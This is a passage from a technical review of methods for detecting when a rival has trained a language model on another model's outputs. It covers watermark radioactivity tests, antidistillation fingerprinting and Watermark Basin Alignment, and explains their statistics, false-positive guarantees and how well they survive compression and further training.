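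The radioactivity test is useful in practice only if teachers watermark their text, and some now do. According to Dao and colleagues, Google watermarks Gemini's text with SynthID-Text, Anthropic has adapted the same scheme for Claude, and OpenAI offers its API customers a watermark called textGrain. Both schemes use the four preceding tokens to choose which tokens to favour. Long windows suit the schemes' main purpose, recognising text, because Dao and colleagues find that they remove most of the bad keys on ordinary prose, though not on code. But Sander and colleagues found almost no trace in a student when the tester had text-only access and the window was four tokens long. They tested neither scheme, and a larger sample or reading mode might recover the signal. Still, a watermark designed for recognising text could easily be poor at detecting students trained on the teacher's output.

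The radioactivity test did poorly as a baseline in 2026. Newer methods try to improve on it by ranking keys with a more sensitive score or, in antidistillation fingerprinting, by choosing the teacher's words so that a student learns the mark more easily.

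## Choosing the teacher's words so that a student absorbs the mark: antidistillation fingerprinting

The green-list watermark boosts every green token equally, however implausible the token is. An implausible token damages the teacher's answer, and a student may learn little from it. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) keeps the secret key and the green lists but changes which green tokens the teacher favours. At each step, the method estimates how training on each possible next token would change a student's tendency to write green tokens, and makes the teacher more likely to choose the tokens that would raise that tendency most. The owner doesn't know which model a rival will train, so the method uses a small model, called the proxy, in place of the student.

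The method adapts *Antidistillation Sampling*, in which Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) altered a teacher's token probabilities so that its reasoning became much less useful for training students. Xu and colleagues use the same mathematics to leave a mark in the student instead of making it worse. As Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) note in *Asking Back*, "antidistillation" can therefore mean either degrading the student or making the distillation detectable.

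### From a training step to a formula

Let $q_t$ be the probability that the proxy gives to token $t$ in some context, $S$ the green list there, and $L=\sum_{t\in S}q_t$ the proxy's total probability of writing a green token. If the proxy trains on $t$, its weights move in the direction that raises $\log q_t$ fastest. For a small step, $L$ then changes in proportion to

$$\Delta_t=\langle\nabla\log q_t,\;\nabla L\rangle ,$$

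the inner product of two gradients over the proxy's weights. The score is positive if learning to write $t$ also makes green tokens more likely in general. Computing it directly would take a separate backward pass through the proxy for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the teacher's answer, which is far too slow.

Xu and colleagues get around this by working with logits instead of weights. If the logit of token $i$ rises slightly, $L$ changes at the rate

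$$r_i=q_i\,(\mathbf 1[i\in S]-L),$$

where $\mathbf 1[i\in S]$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other. Training on $t$ pushes up the logit of $t$ and pushes every logit down in proportion to its token's probability. The complication is that all the logits depend on the same weights, so a push on one also moves others. A matrix $K$ records these side effects, with one entry for each pair of tokens.

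The isotropic approximation replaces $K$ with a multiple of the identity matrix. This amounts to assuming that a push on one logit leaves the others alone, and that all logits respond equally easily. The score then reduces to $r_t$ minus a quantity that is the same for every token. Subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change any probability, so that part drops out, leaving

$$\Delta_t=q_t\,(\mathbf 1[t\in S]-L).$$

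The software adds $\lambda\Delta_t$ to the teacher's logit for $t$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the mark, and the teacher then samples as usual. According to Xu and colleagues, the only extra computation is one forward pass through the proxy per token.

The approximation is provably exact if the proxy's only trainable part is its last linear layer, which converts the model's internal state into logits. Fine-tuning normally changes deeper layers too, and then changing the logit for "large" probably also changes the logit for "big". The formula also counts only what a student learns about the context it trained on, while the owner will test the student on other contexts. The derivation is therefore a good reason to try the formula, but experiments have to show whether it produces a stronger mark.

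### An example with four tokens

Suppose the next word could be "so", "thus", "hence" or "ergo", only "so" and "ergo" are green, and the teacher and the proxy assign the same probabilities. Then the total green probability is $L=0.50+0.05=0.55$. The score is $0.50\times(1-0.55)=0.225$ for "so" and $0.30\times(0-0.55)=-0.165$ for "thus". The table compares the effect of $\lambda=4$ with that of an ordinary green-list watermark tuned to give the same total green probability, 83%.

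| Token | Green? | Original probability | Score $\Delta_t$ | With $\lambda=4$ | Ordinary watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | yes | 0.50 | +0.225 | 0.795 | 0.755 |
| thus | no | 0.30 | −0.165 | 0.100 | 0.113 |
| hence | no | 0.15 | −0.083 | 0.070 | 0.057 |
| ergo | yes | 0.05 | +0.023 | 0.035 | 0.075 |

The ordinary watermark makes the odd word "ergo" more likely, while the new method makes it less likely even though it is green.

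The experiments used much larger values of $\lambda$, from 64 upwards. If two words are equally likely and one is green, $\lambda=64$ makes the teacher choose the green one practically every time. If the proxy is 98% sure of a word that isn't green, and the alternative is green, the same setting raises the alternative from 2% to about 20%. An ordinary watermark with a boost of $\delta=5$, which did about the same damage to the teacher's accuracy in the experiments, would raise it to 75%. (These figures assume a sampling temperature of 1.)

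Work on a related problem supports favouring plausible tokens. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, train a watermark into an owner's model so that the owner can recognise copies of it. They compare sets of green tokens that have the same total probability and get the same boost. Every such set gives the same expected evidence, but boosting the more plausible tokens shifts the text less towards improbable words. Limiting the boost to tokens close to the model's top token gave better text for the same detectability.

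They judge plausibility with the owner's model, whereas Xu and colleagues use the proxy, which is weaker than the teacher. Suppose the proxy splits its probability evenly between a right digit and a wrong one, the wrong one is green, and the teacher gives the wrong one a probability of only 1%. At $\lambda=64$ the teacher will almost certainly write the wrong digit. The mark can therefore introduce the proxy's mistakes into the teacher's answers, which may explain part of the accuracy loss reported below.

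The choice of proxy mattered for the original antidistillation sampling. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes a trial in which the teacher's accuracy fell to 21% after a 3-billion-parameter proxy was replaced with one half the size and the strength was left unchanged. An owner who changes the proxy probably has to tune the strength again.

### The test and its conservative p-value

To test a suspect, the owner collects $n$ unfinished pieces of text, called contexts, and measures how likely the suspect is to continue them with a green token. If the owner has access to token probabilities, they compute the total probability the suspect assigns to green tokens after each context and average it over the contexts. If the owner can see only text, they sample one token after each context and compute the share that are green. In both cases, the result is denoted $g$.

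No two contexts may end in the same window of tokens, because the window determines the green list. The null hypothesis is that the suspect's output is independent of the key. If it is true, $g$ is an average of $n$ independent quantities, each between 0 and 1 and each with mean $\gamma$, the green share of the vocabulary. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, for $g>\gamma$,

$$p=e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}.$$

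If $\gamma=0.5$ and $g=0.51$, the excess is one percentage point. With 10,000 contexts, the exponent is $-2\times10{,}000\times0.0001=-2$, so $p=0.135$, which is no real evidence. With 100,000 contexts, the exponent is $-20$ and $p\approx2\times10^{-9}$.

The formula gives a loose upper bound on the tail probability. For 10,000 yes-or-no outcomes, the standard deviation of $g$ is $\sqrt{0.25/10{,}000}=0.005$. The observed excess is two standard deviations, so the usual approximation to the binomial distribution gives $p\approx0.02$. An owner working at the 5% level would reject the null hypothesis with the binomial calculation but not with Hoeffding's. With the same one-point excess, reaching $p=0.01$ takes about 13,500 contexts under the binomial and about 23,000 under Hoeffding, or 70% more. The advantage of Hoeffding's inequality is that it covers both kinds of access, because it requires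 only independence and values between 0 and 1. Averages of probabilities meet those conditions but don't follow a binomial distribution.

The bound relies on the independence assumption, so the owner must also skip any window that has already occurred in the same context, as in the radioactivity test. Like the binomial proof, it holds on average over keys, so the false-positive rate for a particular key can exceed it.

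Text-only testing is also harder in practice. A tester with the suspect model's weights can score every position in an answer with one forward pass, but a customer who samples one token per context needs a separate query for each context. Testing 100,000 contexts therefore takes 100,000 queries, compared with about 10,000 for the text-only radioactivity test. The service must also let customers submit part of an answer for the model to continue, which not all chatbots allow.

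### Results in mathematics, conversation and code

Xu and colleagues compared their method with the ordinary green-list watermark on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), OASST1 (conversations), and MBPP (short programming tasks). Both methods used $\gamma=0.5$, a two-token window, and the same test.

| | Mathematics and conversation | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 7,473 and 8,192 | 674 |
| Teacher | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
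| Proxy | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B |
| Student | same as the proxy, or Llama-3.2-3B | same as the proxy, or Llama-3.2-3B |
| Measure of the teacher's quality | correct answers; for conversation, probability under the unmarked teacher | programs that pass their tests |

The students were trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, for one pass through the mathematics and conversation data and three passes through the code data. For the main results, the test contexts came from new answers by the marked teacher to the same prompts. The test therefore didn't use the training answers, but it did use the training prompts, which a real owner often wouldn't know.

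In all three domains, the new method gave lower p-values than the ordinary watermark for the same quality of teacher output. At one level of accuracy in mathematics, the p-value was 0.01 with the new method and 0.09 with the watermark. The advantage was less consistent when the owner tested with the exact answers the student had trained on. In that test, the two methods did about equally well in code, and in mathematics when the student differed from the proxy. An owner who has kept the answers given to a rival may therefore gain little from using the proxy.

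When the student and the proxy were the same model, even a strong mark hardly reduced the student's accuracy in mathematics, so a rival would have little reason to suspect the data. But an owner can't count on a rival choosing the same model as the proxy.

These p-values are much weaker than the ones below $10^{-30}$ from the radioactivity experiments, probably in part because of how the student trained. Xu and colleagues trained ten students for each of several fine-tuning methods, all on mathematics answers from a teacher whose mark had cut its accuracy to about half. With text-only access and LoRA training, the geometric mean p-value was 0.03 for antidistillation fingerprinting and 0.18 for the ordinary watermark. Training all the weights for one pass gave 0.15 against 0.76, and for three passes 0.0003 against 0.20. The new method gave the lower p-value each time, but when a student went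 through the data only once, the p-value was often too weak to use in court.

### One hundred marked students and one hundred controls

Xu and colleagues also measured false-positive and false-negative rates, because a test with a lower average p-value doesn't necessarily detect more students. They trained 100 students on marked mathematics answers and 100 controls on the same teacher's unmarked answers. They set the strength of each mark so that the teacher's accuracy was similar, at 67% with the new method and 66% with the ordinary watermark.

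In the hardest setting, the student differed from the proxy, the tester saw only text, and the test contexts came from fresh answers. The new method identified 55% of the marked students with no false positives among the controls. The ordinary watermark identified 24%. Sampling error could shift either figure by up to about ten points, too little to explain the gap.

The controls were all distilled from the teacher, but the test correctly did not flag them, because its null hypothesis concerns the key and their training data didn't depend on the key. This is good evidence that resemblance to the teacher does not by itself trigger the test.

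The "no false positives" result uses a threshold chosen after seeing the p-values of the 100 controls, just below the lowest one. If a new control is equally likely to take any rank among the 101, it has about a 1% chance of having the lowest p-value. At 95% confidence, the false-positive rate at that threshold is below about 3%, the same bound as for zero false alarms in 100 trials. Xu and colleagues also checked the controls' p-values and found that, in every setting, the share below any threshold was no higher than the threshold itself.

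That is enough to compare two methods and to rule out large errors in the formula, but the validity of very small p-values still depends on the proof, as in the radioactivity test. The controls were also all small models trained on answers to the same school mathematics problems, so they are a poor guide to how a large commercial model would score.

Xu and colleagues also point out that companies accused of distillation have no way to clear themselves. A test with 55% power helps only a little. If the false-positive rate is close to zero, a negative result lowers a prior probability of guilt of 50% to about 31%.

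### The price in answer quality

The 55% figure depends on a mark so strong that the teacher gets a third of school mathematics problems wrong, and nobody could sell such a model. At a milder strength of $\lambda=64$, the teacher still got about 80% right, and the sample answers read normally. At $\lambda=172$, accuracy was about 60%. In one sample problem at this strength, a worker earns $18 an hour, with overtime at one and a half times that rate after eight hours, and works five ten-hour days. The marked teacher calculated the pay as $237.60 instead of $990. At $\lambda=384$, with accuracy around 40%, it added 25 roses, 40 tulips and 35 daisies and got 105 instead of 100. Xu and colleagues found the ordinary watermark's output more repetitive at similar accuracy, and one of its answers at the 60% level ended in a long run of meaningless symbols.

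Accuracy on multiple-choice questions may even understate the damage, because a model can answer them correctly and still write poorly. Hwang and colleagues re-examined a French-language watermark that its developers had considered nearly harmless because it lowered accuracy on a French benchmark only from 0.64 to 0.61. In open-ended writing, perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a language model, rose from 4.63 to 28.27, and the average score from a language-model judge fell from 7.76 to 3.73.

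Some detectable watermarks do less harm. In *TextSeal*'s trial, students gained 10 to 15 percentage points on GSM8K whether or not their teacher's reasoning was watermarked. However, the tester had the exact training traces. An owner without them can make up for a weaker mark by scoring more contexts. Hwang and colleagues similarly argue that a watermark for testing a model can be sparser than one for recognising text, because the test can combine many answers, while a text watermark has to show up in a single one. For a commercial model, a weaker mark seems more realistic than giving customers wrong answers, as long as the owner can send enough queries without the suspect's developer noticing.

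### Marking only suspicious requests

Xu and colleagues don't expect a leading developer to degrade its answers for everyone, so they suggest applying the mark only when a series of requests looks like an attempt to extract the model. A student would then probably train on a mixture of marked and unmarked answers. They simulated this in mathematics with strong marks, which left the teacher with 52% accuracy under antidistillation fingerprinting and 47% under the ordinary watermark. Both methods left a weaker trace in the student as the marked share fell, and little trace when it was very small. Antidistillation fingerprinting did better at most shares.

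Chang and colleagues later measured the effect of dilution with a different detector and a gentler watermark. At a 1% false-positive rate, they detected more than 90% of students when at least 75% of the training traces carried the mark, but did no better than chance when 10% or fewer of the traces carried it. Selective marking therefore works only if the owner recognises most of the collectors' queries as they arrive. That is difficult when collectors spread their queries over many accounts, because no single account's queries look like extraction. Honest customers with unusual habits, such as a company that runs thousands of mathematics problems through the model, could also get worse answers without knowing why.

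Selective marking would leave fewer innocent explanations for a positive result than marking every answer. If ordinary users receive unmarked text, the answers they post online carry no mark, so a web crawl is less likely to explain the result. An owner who used a separate key for flagged accounts could argue that the suspect's training data included text served to those accounts, though the suspect could still have obtained that text through someone else.

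### Rewording, and marks made of content

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* doesn't test what happens when a rival rewords the answers before training on them. Yang and colleagues cite several earlier attacks in which rewording removed token-level marks from the student while preserving the knowledge. The new method chooses better tokens, but the mark still consists of particular tokens following particular windows, so it is probably vulnerable to rewording too.

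Other designs put the mark in the content of the answer. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) have a second language model rewrite the teacher's reasoning to include an arbitrary association between a trigger and a target. They later check whether the student has learned that association. They report essentially no false alarms and little harm to the teacher's accuracy. Yang and colleagues instruct the teacher to end its answers with a follow-up question. In their first trial, 99.6% of the student's answers ended with a question mark, compared with 5.1% for a student of the unmodified teacher.

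Marks of this kind can reduce answer quality much less, but their false-positive rates need a different justification. Many chatbots ask follow-up questions without having learned to from this teacher, so a comparison with one control student is weak evidence about other innocent models. An arbitrary association is better, particularly if the owner draws it at random from a large set and records the draw. The owner can then calculate how often an innocent model would produce it by chance, as with the random numbers that a publisher might attach to its articles.

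## Ranking the true key against decoy keys: Watermark Basin Alignment

The radioactivity test and antidistillation fingerprinting both look for tokens that the secret key favours. Chang and colleagues' Watermark Basin Alignment also uses a secret key, but it compares the suspect's answers with text that the teacher generated under the real key and under up to 999 decoy keys. A decoy key comes from the same random generator as the real one, but the owner has never used it on text that customers could collect. An innocent suspect is no more likely to resemble the real key's text than a decoy's, so the real key's rank among the decoys gives a p-value.

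The tester needs only the suspect's text, and the owner needs no record of the answers the suspect's developer collected. The radioactivity test was weakest under these conditions.

### Watermarks that preserve the teacher's probabilities

Chang and colleagues had distortion-free watermarks in mind. A watermark is distortion-free if every token, averaged over the random keys, keeps exactly the probability the unmarked model gave it. The green-list watermark fails this condition because it makes every green token more likely, but the Aaronson–Kirchner scheme meets it. For any one key and window, however, the random numbers the scheme gives the tokens are fixed, so the key still determines which token is chosen, and the owner can detect this.

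With a fixed choice, the same prompt always produces the same answer, and the model can get stuck in a loop if a window recurs within an answer. *TextSeal*, the watermark in most of Chang and colleagues' experiments, avoids these problems by switching at random between two secret keys. In 6,000 comparisons across five languages, human judges saw no difference in quality between its marked and unmarked answers. Switching keys loses some signal, because the detector can't identify which key produced each token and has to average the scores of both. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) merges the keys into one, and its detection rate for 100-token answers is 8 to 22 percentage points higher at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

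### Why token counts fail at low temperature and with long windows

The detector for the Aaronson–Kirchner scheme adds up $-\ln(1-R)$ over the chosen tokens, $R$ being each token's random number. In unmarked text this averages 1 per token. In marked text the average depends on how likely the chosen token was. If its probability was $1/n$, the average is

$$1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n .$$

A token the teacher was certain to write therefore scores 1 on average, the same as unmarked text, while a token with probability ½ averages 1.5. As with the green list, the evidence comes from positions where the teacher could plausibly have written more than one token.

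Temperature controls how random the teacher's sampling is. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares every token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. For two tokens, probabilities of 80% and 20% become 94% and 6%. Their average score falls from 1.38 to 1.18, so the excess over unmarked text roughly halves, and a detector needs about four times as many tokens for the same p-value. A student inherits only part of this excess. In Chang and colleagues' experiments with one-token windows, the radioactivity test detected 43% of students at a nominal 1% false-positive rate when the teacher sampled at temperature 1, 16% at 0.7, and 7% at 0.5.

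Long windows also recur less often, which leaves the text-only radioactivity test with fewer informative tokens to score, a problem already visible in the 2024 experiments. Generating more text from the suspect model doesn't solve this. The test's detection rate peaked within about half a million tokens and then fell, because de-duplication discards repeats of the informative combinations while new uninformative ones accumulate.

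### Turning text into gradients

Chang and colleagues looked for a signal that doesn't depend on exact repetition, starting with experiments on the student's weights. They trained two copies of a base model on the same teacher's answers to the same prompts, the first on marked answers and the second on unmarked ones. They used the change in the second copy's weights as a "task direction". They then removed the part of the first copy's change that lay along this direction and called the rest the "watermark direction".

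They then shifted the marked student's weights step by step along each direction and repeated the radioactivity test, this time with access to the weights. The signal disappeared after a few steps along the watermark direction but survived much larger shifts along the task direction. The "watermark basin" in the method's name is the region where the signal survives. This result is suggestive, but it comes from one student and one key. Training on two different samples of unmarked answers would also produce somewhat different weight changes, so the watermark direction probably contains some ordinary sampling variation.

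A tester who sees only text cannot measure weight changes in the suspect, so the method uses a small clean model, called the probe, in its place. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, let

$$g(x,y)=\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for a set of the probe's weights. This gradient is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the answer more likely. The tester averages it over the suspect's answers to get $\Delta_{\text{sus}}$, and over the teacher's answers under each key $k$ to get $\Delta_k$.

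Comparing these two averages makes sense because of a standard first-order approximation. If the probe takes a small training step of size $\eta$ along $\Delta_k$, the average log-probability that it gives the suspect's answers rises by about

$$\eta\,\langle \Delta_{\text{sus}},\Delta_k\rangle .$$

A large inner product therefore means that training on the teacher's text under key $k$ would help the probe predict the suspect's text. The inner product averages over every pairing of a suspect answer with a teacher answer, so two passages can contribute even if they share no exact window, which is probably why the method handles long windows better.

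The probe is a 3-billion-parameter model by default. Chang and colleagues first train a small set of added weights on about 450 unmarked answers from the teacher, then freeze these weights and compute gradients with respect to them. They collect the suspect's answers to 1,900 prompts and use the first 512 tokens of each answer, or about a million tokens. The teacher answers 512 other prompts under every key. A fixed random projection compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers while approximately preserving inner products.

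The probe doesn't have to belong to the suspect's model family, but its preliminary training matters. With three-token windows and a threshold of 0.1%, the method detected 89% of students when the probe was trained, 33% when the probe's added weights were randomly initialised, and 6% when the base model was used alone.

### Removing what clean models share

Most of an average gradient reflects the subject, the answer format and ordinary language. These components are nearly the same for every key, so the suspect looks similar to all 1,000 keys. Small accidental differences in the shared components can determine which key ranks first.

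To remove them, the tester collects answers from 43 clean models, each at three temperatures, and converts them to gradients with the same probe. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, picks out the 100 main directions. If the columns of $U$ are these directions, the tester keeps only the remainder $\rho$ of each gradient and scores each key by the cosine of the angle between the suspect's remainder and the key's:

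$$\rho=\Delta-UU^\top\Delta,\qquad S(k)=\frac{\langle \rho_{\text{sus}},\rho_k\rangle}{\lVert \rho_{\text{sus}}\rVert\,\lVert \rho_k\rVert}.$$

With one-token windows, this step raised detection at the 5% threshold from 70% to 92%. It also made the false-alarm rate depend less on the key. Without the step, a typical key never gave a false alarm on the clean models, but a key at the 95th percentile gave one in 38% to 44% of cases.

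### The null hypothesis and the proof

The null hypothesis is that the suspect's text on the tested subject carries no information about the real key. The p-value is the rank p-value already described, with decoy keys as the controls, and the proof that it is exact takes three steps:

1. Call the real key $k_0$ and the decoys $k_1,\dots,k_M$. The same generator draws them all independently, and the teacher writes reference text $T_0,\dots,T_M$ under them in the same way. These texts are therefore independent and identically distributed.
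2. Let $Y$ be the suspect's text. If the null hypothesis is true, $Y$ is independent of $k_0$. It is also independent of the decoys, because nobody could have trained on text written under them. Given $Y$, the reference texts are therefore still independent and identically distributed.
3. The tester applies the same scoring rule, with the same probe, prompts and clean models, to every $T_i$. Given $Y$, every ordering of the $M+1$ scores is equally likely, so the real key has a chance of $r/(M+1)$ of ranking in the top $r$.

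If the suspect trained on text written under $k_0$, the second step fails only for the real key, which can then rank higher than it would by chance.

Chang and colleagues write that text can depend on the key only through distillation, but distillation must then include second-hand exposure to watermarked answers posted online.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues could rank a real key among a million others because their token score requires only the existing text and a new key. In Watermark Basin Alignment, the teacher has to generate new text for every decoy key, which takes about 27 minutes on one graphics processor, or about 450 hours for 1,000 keys. The owner does this once for each teacher and subject. Testing each new suspect then takes about 1.6 hours.

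### What the guarantee leaves out for a fixed key

*Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025), which concerns image generators, distinguishes two false-alarm probabilities, one over random keys with the content fixed and one over random content with the key fixed. The rank proof uses the first, so it guarantees that for any given innocent suspect, only a few of the keys the owner might have drawn would trigger a false alarm. But the owner has already drawn one key and will use it on every suspect, so an accused developer needs the second guarantee, that few innocent models would trigger a false alarm with that particular key.

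Dao and colleagues call a test marginally valid if its error rate is correct on average over keys, and conditionally valid if it is correct for the key in use. In their example, the test never flags innocent text under 90% of keys but flags 10% of it under the rest. The average false-positive rate is the stated 1%, but an owner who draws one of the bad keys has a rate of 10%.

Chang and colleagues measured a milder version of this for single keys. At a nominal 5%, the median false-positive rate was 4.3% and the worst was 23% to 26%. One key in ten had a rate of 9.9% or more. If the 129 clean cases were independent and every key had a true rate of 5%, the measured rate at the 95th percentile of keys would be about 8.5%. It was 12% to 13%, so some keys really are worse than others. A sample of this size is also too small to confirm a rate of 0.1% for any single key.

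A more extreme case is TwinMark, a watermark for image classifiers described in *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (Karim, Feigl and colleagues, 2026). The secret key determines a 64-bit message, which the owner's model carries in its outputs and passes on to models trained to imitate them. A tester decodes 64 bits from the suspect model and counts how many match the message. An innocent model should match each bit with probability ½, and Karim and colleagues set the threshold for flagging a model at 46 matches.

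Watermark Basin Alignment tested 30 clean models at a nominal false-positive rate of 0.1%. When each model had its own fresh key, the test flagged none. When the same 100 keys were tried on all 30 models, the test flagged 18 of them with key 28. These were nine of the ten clean teachers and nine of the ten students that imitated those teachers' output scores.

This happens because clean models resemble each other. With the key held fixed, the scores from which the tester decodes the bits had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.98 between models, so different models produced nearly the same 64 bits. Key 28's message happened to match those bits, and once it matched one clean model it was almost certain to match the others. The 18 false alarms are therefore close to a single chance event. They are also consistent with the guarantee, which covers the average over keys. If one key in 600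 flags 60% of clean models and the others flag none, the average false-positive rate is 0.1%.

A key may happen to favour phrases that most language models prefer. Ranking it against decoys partly accounts for this, because the decoys also favour common phrases to varying degrees. But if the true key happens to favour them more than any other key in the thousand, it will tend to rank first for many innocent models.

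### Testing keys, changing keys and stricter thresholds

An owner can test a key on clean models before using it. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* describes trying 50 candidate keys on 100 unmarked texts each and keeping the key whose p-values are closest to uniform. This check is sensible for a text detector but may be too weak for testing a model. Suppose a key makes 50.5% of ordinary tokens green instead of 50%. One hundred texts of 800 characters contain perhaps 20,000 tokens, so the excess is only 1.4 standard deviations and easy to miss. In a binomial test on 100,000 tokens from a model that wasn't trained on the owner's outputs, the same excess is 3.2 standard deviations, which gives a p-value below 0.001.

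The rank test also requires exchangeable keys, and they are no longer exchangeable if the owner selects a real key that gives few false alarms on clean models but draws the decoys without any selection. The owner can avoid this by putting all the keys through the same selection. For example, the owner could draw several thousand keys, discard those that give too many false alarms on clean models, choose the real key at random from the rest, and use the others as decoys. This removes the worst keys and preserves the exact average guarantee. Karim and colleagues apply the same principle to another choice in their method, repeating for every reference key the selection they made for the owner's key.

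How well a key works on future suspects still depends on whether the clean models resemble them. Dao and colleagues found a similar problem in text detection when they set each key's threshold on ordinary unmarked text and then ran the detector on Python code. Every key exceeded its nominal false-positive rate.

Fresh keys are another remedy, but the owner has to introduce them while serving the text. A key drawn after the rival has trained is useless because the rival never saw text marked with it. An owner who changes keys every few months could test several keys against the same suspect, and several independently drawn keys are unlikely to all be bad. However, each key would mark a smaller share of the rival's training data. In the previous section's dilution results, this method did no better than chance when the marked share was 10% or less, so frequent changes could leave no single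 key detectable.

Finally, the owner can require a lower p-value. Under the Markov bound that Dao and colleagues use, a p-value threshold of 0.001 gives 90% confidence, over the random draw of the keys, that the false-positive rate for the owner's own key is at most 1%. Raising the confidence to 99% for the same limit requires a threshold of 0.0001. That takes 9,999 decoys and about 4,500 hours of computing at the speed given above, which a large company could afford for a serious accusation.

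### Results on 1,200 students

The main experiment covered 24 student models, from 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues trained up to 50 copies of each on mathematical reasoning from a watermarked 14-billion-parameter teacher, for a total of 1,200 students at each window length. They ran the text-only radioactivity test on the same answers.

| Test and nominal false-positive rate | One-token window | Two-token window | Three-token window |
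|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark Basin Alignment, 5% | 92% | 86% | 80% |
| Radioactivity test, 5% | 71% | 52% | 20% |
| Watermark Basin Alignment, 0.1% | 79% | 66% | 45% |
| Radioactivity test, 0.1% | 29% | 12% | 1.3% |

As a separate control, Chang and colleagues trained 50 students on unwatermarked answers from the same teacher. The method flagged none of them, so it is unlikely to be merely detecting the teacher's style.

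The table somewhat understates how well the radioactivity test can perform. Its detector can give more weight to positions where the teacher was uncertain, since those provide most of the evidence. In a smaller trial with one-token windows, this weighting raised the detection rate at the 0.1% level from 28% to 60%. With three-token windows, the rate at that level stayed at 2%.

Many of the students that the method misses failed to learn mathematics, but some learned it well. Chang and colleagues argue that the first group makes up most of the misses, so a developer can't escape detection without giving up the benefit of distillation. However, with three-token windows and a 0.1% threshold, the method detected 92% of students based on Qwen3-8B-Instruct and only 24% of those based on Qwen3-8B-Base, although both groups solved nearly 90% of school mathematics problems.

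The two tests also miss different students. Those based on Gemma-2-2B learned little mathematics, and with one-token windows the new method detected 7% of them, while the radioactivity test detected 88%. An owner could sensibly run both tests and apply a Bonferroni correction.

Detection rates depended heavily on the training conditions. The next table gives the rates at the 0.1% level with three-token windows, for groups of 50 or 100 students that all started from the same 3-billion-parameter model.

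| Condition | Watermark Basin Alignment | Radioactivity test |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 88% | 1% |
| Teacher: gpt-oss-120B | 30% | 2% |
| Teacher: QwQ-32B | 91% | 42% |
| Teacher: Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 64% |
| Temperature 0.7 instead of 1 | 62% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 instead of 1 | 22% | 0% |
| Watermark: Aaronson–Kirchner | 100% | 0% |
| Watermark: SynthID | 78% | 4% |
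| Watermark: green list | 34% | 2% |

The rows for different teachers are not perfectly comparable, because students of the last three teachers trained on the data for eight passes instead of three, and their thresholds come from false-positive rates measured on clean models rather than from nominal p-values. The radioactivity test did best with teachers whose students repeat themselves. Students of Llama-3.1-8B repeated 92% of their two-word sequences, compared with 65% for students of gpt-oss-120B, the largest teacher and the hardest one for Watermark Basin Alignment. Watermark Basin Alignment needed no redesign for the other watermarks, and the owner only had to produce new reference text under each one.

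Detection also depends on how many weights the student trains. The main experiments used LoRA at rank 512, a large setting. With three-token windows and a 1% false-positive rate, the detection rate was 100% at rank 512 but 16% at rank 16, which adds far fewer weights.

### The subject and the system prompt

The 1,200 students answered under the same system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) that the teacher had when it wrote their training data. A real owner usually wouldn't know which prompt the rival used. With a neutral prompt and new questions from the same mathematics collection, detection at the 0.1% level with three-token windows fell from 80–90% to 45%.

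The owner also has to guess what data the rival trained on, because detection drops when the test questions come from a different source. With three-token windows and a 1% threshold, the method detected 83% of students when the test questions came from the collection used in training. Although the training data was all mathematics, the rate fell to 38% with another set of competition mathematics problems and 10% with school mathematics. It was 4% with programming tasks and 1% with general conversation. With one-token windows, the radioactivity test detected 19% of students on programming tasks, compared with 5% for this method.

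A positive result therefore gives information about the subject of the copied text, but a negative one is hard to interpret unless the owner has tried many subjects. Each additional subject needs its own reference text for every key and adds another p-value to the correction for multiple tests.

### After compression and further training

Developers often compress a model before release. Quantization stores the weights less precisely, and pruning sets the smallest ones to zero. Storing each weight in eight bits, or pruning 10% of them, left the students usable and lowered detection by at most three percentage points. Stronger compression often reduced detection much more, but it also made the students worse at mathematics.

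At the 5% threshold, the method also flagged every student after further training with reinforcement learning on mathematics, logic puzzles or instruction following. But each group had only 10 to 20 students, and this training changed the weights by a total distance of only 0.05 to 0.25, compared with 2.7 to 4.8 for the supervised training described next. A commercial developer may use far more reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the signal would survive in a finished product.

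Ordinary supervised training on clean text had a much larger effect. After the students trained on 1,900 clean reasoning examples about code and science, the detection rate at the 5% threshold fell to between 3% and 6%, which is no better than chance. After training on clean mathematics questions in several languages, it was between 21% and 33%. The radioactivity test with one-token windows held up better, detecting 39% of students after the code and science training and 63% after the multilingual training. Further ordinary training can therefore remove or reverse the new method's advantage.

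Chang and colleagues argue that the watermark remains in the weights even though it no longer shows in the text. Part of their evidence is that the radioactivity test, given the weights and the exact answers used in training, still identified at least 92% of these students at the 5% level. But they acknowledge in an appendix that this shows the student remembers those answers, not that the watermark survives. On new prompts, the test's detection rate fell by 41 to 87 percentage points.

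The later training also moved the weights almost at right angles to the watermark direction. This is only weak evidence that the watermark survived, because two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. An owner with access to the weights, perhaps through a court order, would have a better chance of detecting the watermark, especially with a record of the original answers. But the experiments don't show that the watermark always survives later training.

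Chang and colleagues also tested deliberate attempts to remove the watermark, and the stronger ones defeated both text-only tests in most cases.

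## Testing for shared ancestry: training order, weights and similar answers

All the tests so far require the owner to have marked the teacher's text before the rival collected it. An owner who didn't may still be able to use randomness from the teacher's training. Developers normally start from random weights and feed in the training data in random order. Two tests use these random choices to compute exact p-values, much as a watermark test uses a random key. A third test compares how often models give the same answers, without using either random choice.

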